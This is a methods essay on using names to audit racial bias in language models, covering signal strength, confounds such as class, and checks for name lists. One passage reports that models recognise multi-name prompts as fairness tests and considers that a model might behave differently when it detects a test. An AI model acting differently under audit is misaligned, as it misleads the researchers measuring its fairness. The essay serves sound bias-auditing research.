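Gaddis's respondents gave surnames less weight than the census figures justify, and language models can depart from the census much further. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked three models for advice on health, salaries and legal rights. Some prompts included the user's first name in a line before the question. The researchers took these names from three published datasets, choosing the 50 most strongly associated with each combination of race and gender.

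The models also had to classify each user as Black, White or unknown. GPT-5.2 classified 35.6% of the users with Black names as Black when the names came from Rosenman and colleagues' voter files. The figure was 11.9% for names from a dataset by Konstantinos Tzioumis and 8.6% for names from Elder and Hayes. The Elder and Hayes list included Johnson, King and Wanda, which few readers would take as clear signs of race.

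The published figures for LLaMA-3.1, a smaller model, are detailed enough to calculate the signal strength. With the voter-file names, the model classified 11.5% of Black-named users as Black. Of all the users it classified as Black, 86.7% had Black names, so it also classified about 1.8% of White-named users as Black. The signal strength was therefore about 0.10. For the other two lists it was about 0.03, so by the formula a test with those names would show only about 3% of t.

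By contrast, when Morla and colleagues asked four models about the thirty full names in their study, every answer matched the intended race. These names included surnames, and the question was about the name itself. Tonneau and colleagues told the models to look for clues such as phrasing, cultural references and health concerns, which may have drawn attention away from the name. Whether a model recognizes the intended race therefore depends on the question as well as the name.

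The race that the models inferred predicted their advice better than the race the researchers had signalled. Tonneau and colleagues found that inferred race was a significant predictor in seven of nine combinations of model and task, and in those seven it had a larger effect than signalled race. GPT-5.2 recommended asking for a salary $1,239 higher when it inferred a Black user rather than a White one. By the formula, the voter-file names could transmit at most 35.6% of that difference, or $441, and the Elder and Hayes names at most $107. These figures are rough, because many of the prompts stated the user's race outright and may have had other effects.

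### Whether the response is proportional

The formula also assumes that the average response changes in proportion to p. This is reasonable for a large group of employers who each make a definite guess. If 35% of them take Ms. Williams to be Black, 35% respond to her as a Black applicant. The assumption fails if the employers who recognise the name also discriminate most.

A single language model that is uncertain about a person's race may not respond in proportion to its uncertainty. If it ignores race until it is almost sure, Williams, Johnson and Smith would produce no gap, while Diallo would produce all of t. A model trained to avoid overt discrimination might instead correct for bias only when race is obvious, so the names most exclusive to one racial group would produce the smallest gap.

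A model might also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested for fairness. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, showed five models prompts they had been given earlier and asked what each request was for. The models described the request as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time when the prompt contained four identical applications under names from four racial groups, and never when it contained a single application. Presenting one name at a time therefore makes a model less likely to detect the test.

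A model can also recognise what a name suggests without acting on it. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), Abdullah X tested eight models with Chilean surnames that suggest high or ordinary social status. The models first divided 100 probability points among possible status levels for each surname, then scored matched profiles for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid. Across models, the correlation between the strength of the status association and the effect on the scores was 0.20, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models.

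This result is consistent with the formula, because t may have been close to zero in most of the models, but it shows why a null result needs a measure of signal strength. Gemini 3.6 Flash assigned elite surnames a probability of high status 62 percentage points higher than common ones, while the difference for DeepSeek V3.2 was only 10 points. For both models, the effect on the scores was within 0.10 standard deviations of zero. Dividing that margin by the signal strength limits t to about 0.16 standard deviations for Gemini but only to 1.0 for DeepSeek, so DeepSeek could have responded strongly to perceived status and still passed the test.

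### Other signals in the names

Names can affect responses through associations other than race. Adding a term u for the difference these associations make gives:

Measured gap = t × signal strength + u

Dividing by the signal strength no longer recovers t, because it also enlarges u. With Williams, Johnson and Smith on one list and Miller, Baker and Murphy on the other, this would multiply u by 4.4. Correcting for a weak signal can therefore make a slight response to class or familiarity look like a substantial racial bias.

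The selection rule affects u as well as the signal strength. A 90% cut-off brings in rare and immigrant surnames, and rare surnames may have their own effect. Abdullah X found that Qwen 3.7 Max scored profiles with a name lower than those without one, by 3.3 points for common surnames and 5.8 for rare ones, although the estimate for rare surnames was imprecise. Bhetwal and colleagues found that the number of tokens in a first name made little difference to how often small models chose it, so rarity may matter more because a name is unfamiliar than because of how models split it into tokens.

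Lists can differ in the social class their names suggest, even when recognition of race is perfect. In tests by Morla and colleagues, one model classified 93% of the Black names as lower status, while the Qwen model classified none of them that way. The same list can therefore have a different u for each model.

Text can also change a model's answers without any sign that the model has inferred race. When Tonneau and colleagues rewrote prompts in African American English, OLMo-2 never classified the user as Black. Yet these prompts produced some of the largest differences in the study: the outcome was 8% higher or 8% lower than with the standard version, depending on the task. The model was probably responding to the wording itself. Without u, the formula would have predicted no gap.

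### Clear signals and the names people have

Whether a small gap is an error depends on what the researcher wants to know. If the question is how readers respond to a clear sign that someone is Black, exclusive surnames are suitable as long as readers recognise them, because most people with these surnames are Black. A small gap measured with Williams, Johnson and Smith would underestimate that response.

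To measure the effect of Black people's actual surnames on how they fare, a researcher should sample names in proportion to their frequency within the group, so that Williams appears far more often than Diallo. A small gap can be the correct result, because most Black Americans have surnames that signal race weakly, which limits the effect that surnames alone can have on them.

The White names need the same treatment. In 2010, the three most common surnames among White people were Smith, Johnson and Miller, two of which were also among the top three for Black people. If names are drawn from each group's top three in proportion to how many people in that group have them, the average Black share is 36.4% for the Black sample and 23.4% for the White one, so the signal strength is only 0.13. If t is −10 points, the expected gap is −1.3 points. Reporting that gap as the response to perceived race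 would understate the response by a factor of almost eight.

The lists of Wei and colleagues serve neither of these purposes well. Putting Smith and Johnson only on the Black list raises the signal strength from 0.13 to 0.23, but the signal is still not clear, and the White list becomes unrepresentative.

Even a representative sample of names measures only the harm that names cause. If a prompt gives only a title and surname, a Black applicant and a White applicant who are both named Ms. Smith look identical. An employer may treat them the same on paper but differently at an interview. For full applications, the researcher also needs a representative sample of first names, since a first name may reveal race when the surname does not.

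Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) connect this distinction to American discrimination law in *What's in a Name?* Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race. Disparate impact means that a practice affects groups differently without sound justification, even if it does not refer to race. Salinas and colleagues argue that name-swap tests identify the effect of names, not of race itself, and so provide evidence more relevant to disparate impact.

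One study used the 40 first names whose race respondents in Gaddis's survey agreed on most, then gave every Black person the surname Washington and every White person the surname Becker. These names are better suited to measuring the response to a clear racial signal than to estimating the average effect on Black Americans, which would require sampling names by how common they are. A disparity between these names could still harm the people who have them.

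### Earlier and current language models

Salinas and colleagues first released their results in 2024 and revised them in January 2025. They tested GPT-4 and five other models that are now well out of date. Using 42 prompts, they asked the models for numbers, such as an opening offer for a used bicycle, a starting salary or a candidate's chance of winning an election. Repeating each prompt 100 times for each of 40 names produced 168,000 responses.

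Advice was generally worse for Black and female names. The main exception was basketball, where the predictions favoured Black athletes. Adding descriptive detail sometimes reduced the differences and sometimes increased them, but adding a relevant number, such as the bicycle's market value, removed them in most scenarios. Salinas and colleagues also compared the 40 names individually and found that the result was not due to a few outliers.

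Studies of more recent models have mostly found small or undetectable differences. Vohra and Ravikiran put 40 names on the same applications for jobs, loans and urgent medical care, and made 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated an application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision or ranked four applications. The 36 planned contrasts covered four demographic comparisons for each setting and response format, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

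In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than White applicants', a difference that was not statistically significant after the correction. The results rule out an advantage larger than 0.084 points. The upper limit on t depends on how well the models recognised the names, which the study did not measure. It would be 0.09 points if the signal strength were 0.9, and 0.37 points if it were 0.23.

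The order of the applications mattered about as much as race or gender. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic difference was 0.049, but the gap between the two could be due to chance. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* describes the competing effect as a difference between rating and ranking, but Vohra and Ravikiran found no reliable difference between those formats. Order also had a strong effect in Bhetwal and colleagues' experiment, where the odds of choosing the first of two names were 2.5 to 22 times the odds of choosing the second.

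The pain-management study made 1,386 comparisons of pain ratings and opioid recommendations by patients' race and sex, across 24 configurations of 17 models. None remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Six remained significant under a narrower correction within one configuration. All six favoured Black patients and came from prompts that stated the patient's race instead of signalling it with a name.

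Tonneau and colleagues tested whether different signals of race lead to the same conclusion. Across 14.8 million prompts, they compared first names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit statements such as "User is a Black male". In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals produced significant racial gaps in opposite directions. A researcher using only one signal would have found a different direction from the majority of signals 32.4% of the time.

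Names were rarely the sign of race whose results differed from the others, and the three name lists changed the models' answers very similarly across prompts, with a correlation of about 0.99. This does not prove that the lists are interchangeable for measuring bias, because Black and White names also had a correlation of about 0.99 with each other. The figure therefore mostly reflects the effect of adding any name to a prompt. The study tested no surnames, and it shows most clearly that a result based on names may not apply to other signs of race.

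### Which disagreements names can explain

A weak racial signal shrinks the measured gap but cannot reverse it, as long as readers associate the Black list with Black people more than they do the White list. The choice of names could therefore explain why one study finds a large gap and another finds a small or undetectable one in the same direction. The null result of Darolia and colleagues may be an example.

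Unclear names are a less convincing explanation for why Salinas and colleagues found gaps and more recent studies did not. Part of the pain-management study used names such as Jamal Washington and Lakisha Washington, which are about as clear as those in the earlier work. But the models had changed, and so had the amount of information in the prompts. Salinas and colleagues found that the same names produced large gaps when the prompt had no numerical guide and almost none when it did. Medical cases and full job applications also give a model more information than an offer for an unspecified bicycle.

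Some differences in measured bias cannot be due to the names, because the lists were identical. Vohra and Ravikiran tested a benchmark on charitable aid in which models had favoured minority applicants when rating them but penalised some of them when ranking them. They used the same 40 names and did not find this reversal in hiring, lending or medical care. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* compared fourteen models using one design and found that only one favoured White-coded names, so this difference comes from the models.

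The trait being rated can also change the conclusion. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* found that a model could look unbiased towards people with minority names, or even favourable to them, when rating hireability. But the models rated all four minority groups lower on self-discipline. A researcher who measured only hireability would have missed this with any list of names.

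Signal strength alone cannot explain why two studies find gaps in opposite directions. The readers may differ, the names may suggest different things about class or origin, or the response may not be proportional to the signal.

### Checks on a name list

Researchers should measure recognition in the readers they are testing. With a language model, they should ask about each name in a separate session, keep the address and other context the same as in the main experiment, and allow "unknown" as an answer. They should check both lists, because the signal strength also depends on how often readers misread the White names. If a model refuses to answer, they should report the signal strength as unknown.

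Comparing two lists can then test the formula. Suppose the signal strength is 0.80 for exclusive surnames and 0.20 for common ones. If the gap comes only from perceived race and the response is proportional to signal strength, the gap should be four times as large with the exclusive list. Equal gaps would suggest that something else about the names matters, or that the model responds equally to weak and strong signals.

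Using many names improves precision more than repeating a few names many times. If the true responses to names within a group have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, a comparison with five names per group has a standard error of at least 0.32 points, however often the researcher repeats the prompts. With 50 names per group, the minimum falls to 0.10. Every name should also appear on the same texts. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's additional checks, a flawed schedule accidentally gave weaker applications to the Black names. The apparent penalty of 0.32 points fell to 0.01 when they compared names on the same applications.

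If the conclusion is meant to apply beyond the names on the list, the analysis should treat those names as a random sample of all the names the selection rule could have produced. A mixed-effects model does this by giving each name its own deviation from the group average, but it needs enough names to separate these deviations from the effect of race. When Vohra and Ravikiran added data to their ranking experiment, one such model attributed much of the variation to names and gave an interval five times as wide as before. They switched to a simpler analysis that was more precise but did not allow for differences between names. Names differed very little in their rating experiment, so the 40 names probably did not distort that result.

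Removing one name at a time shows whether a result depends on any single name. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, one model, gemma3, appeared to rate pain slightly higher for every other group than for White men. Only two names represented White men, and the difference came almost entirely from one of them. The other patients' ratings averaged 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. Because all seven comparisons used the same two men as the reference, one unusual name shifted every result in the same direction.

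Researchers should also repeat identical prompts to measure how much the answers vary by chance. In the same study, another model gave different pain ratings in 35% of pairs of identical prompts run with different random seeds. A similar rate of change after swapping the name would not be evidence of bias. Some researchers also add an artificial disparity to the data to check that their analysis can detect it. This tests the statistics but does not show that the model recognised the names.

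Researchers should publish the full list of surnames with the rule that produced it. They should state the census year, whether the ranking used P(race | surname) or P(surname | race), any cut-offs, how often each name appeared and how they treated surnames shared by several groups. Other researchers can then use the names to calculate the group shares, measure recognition in newer models and repeat the experiment.
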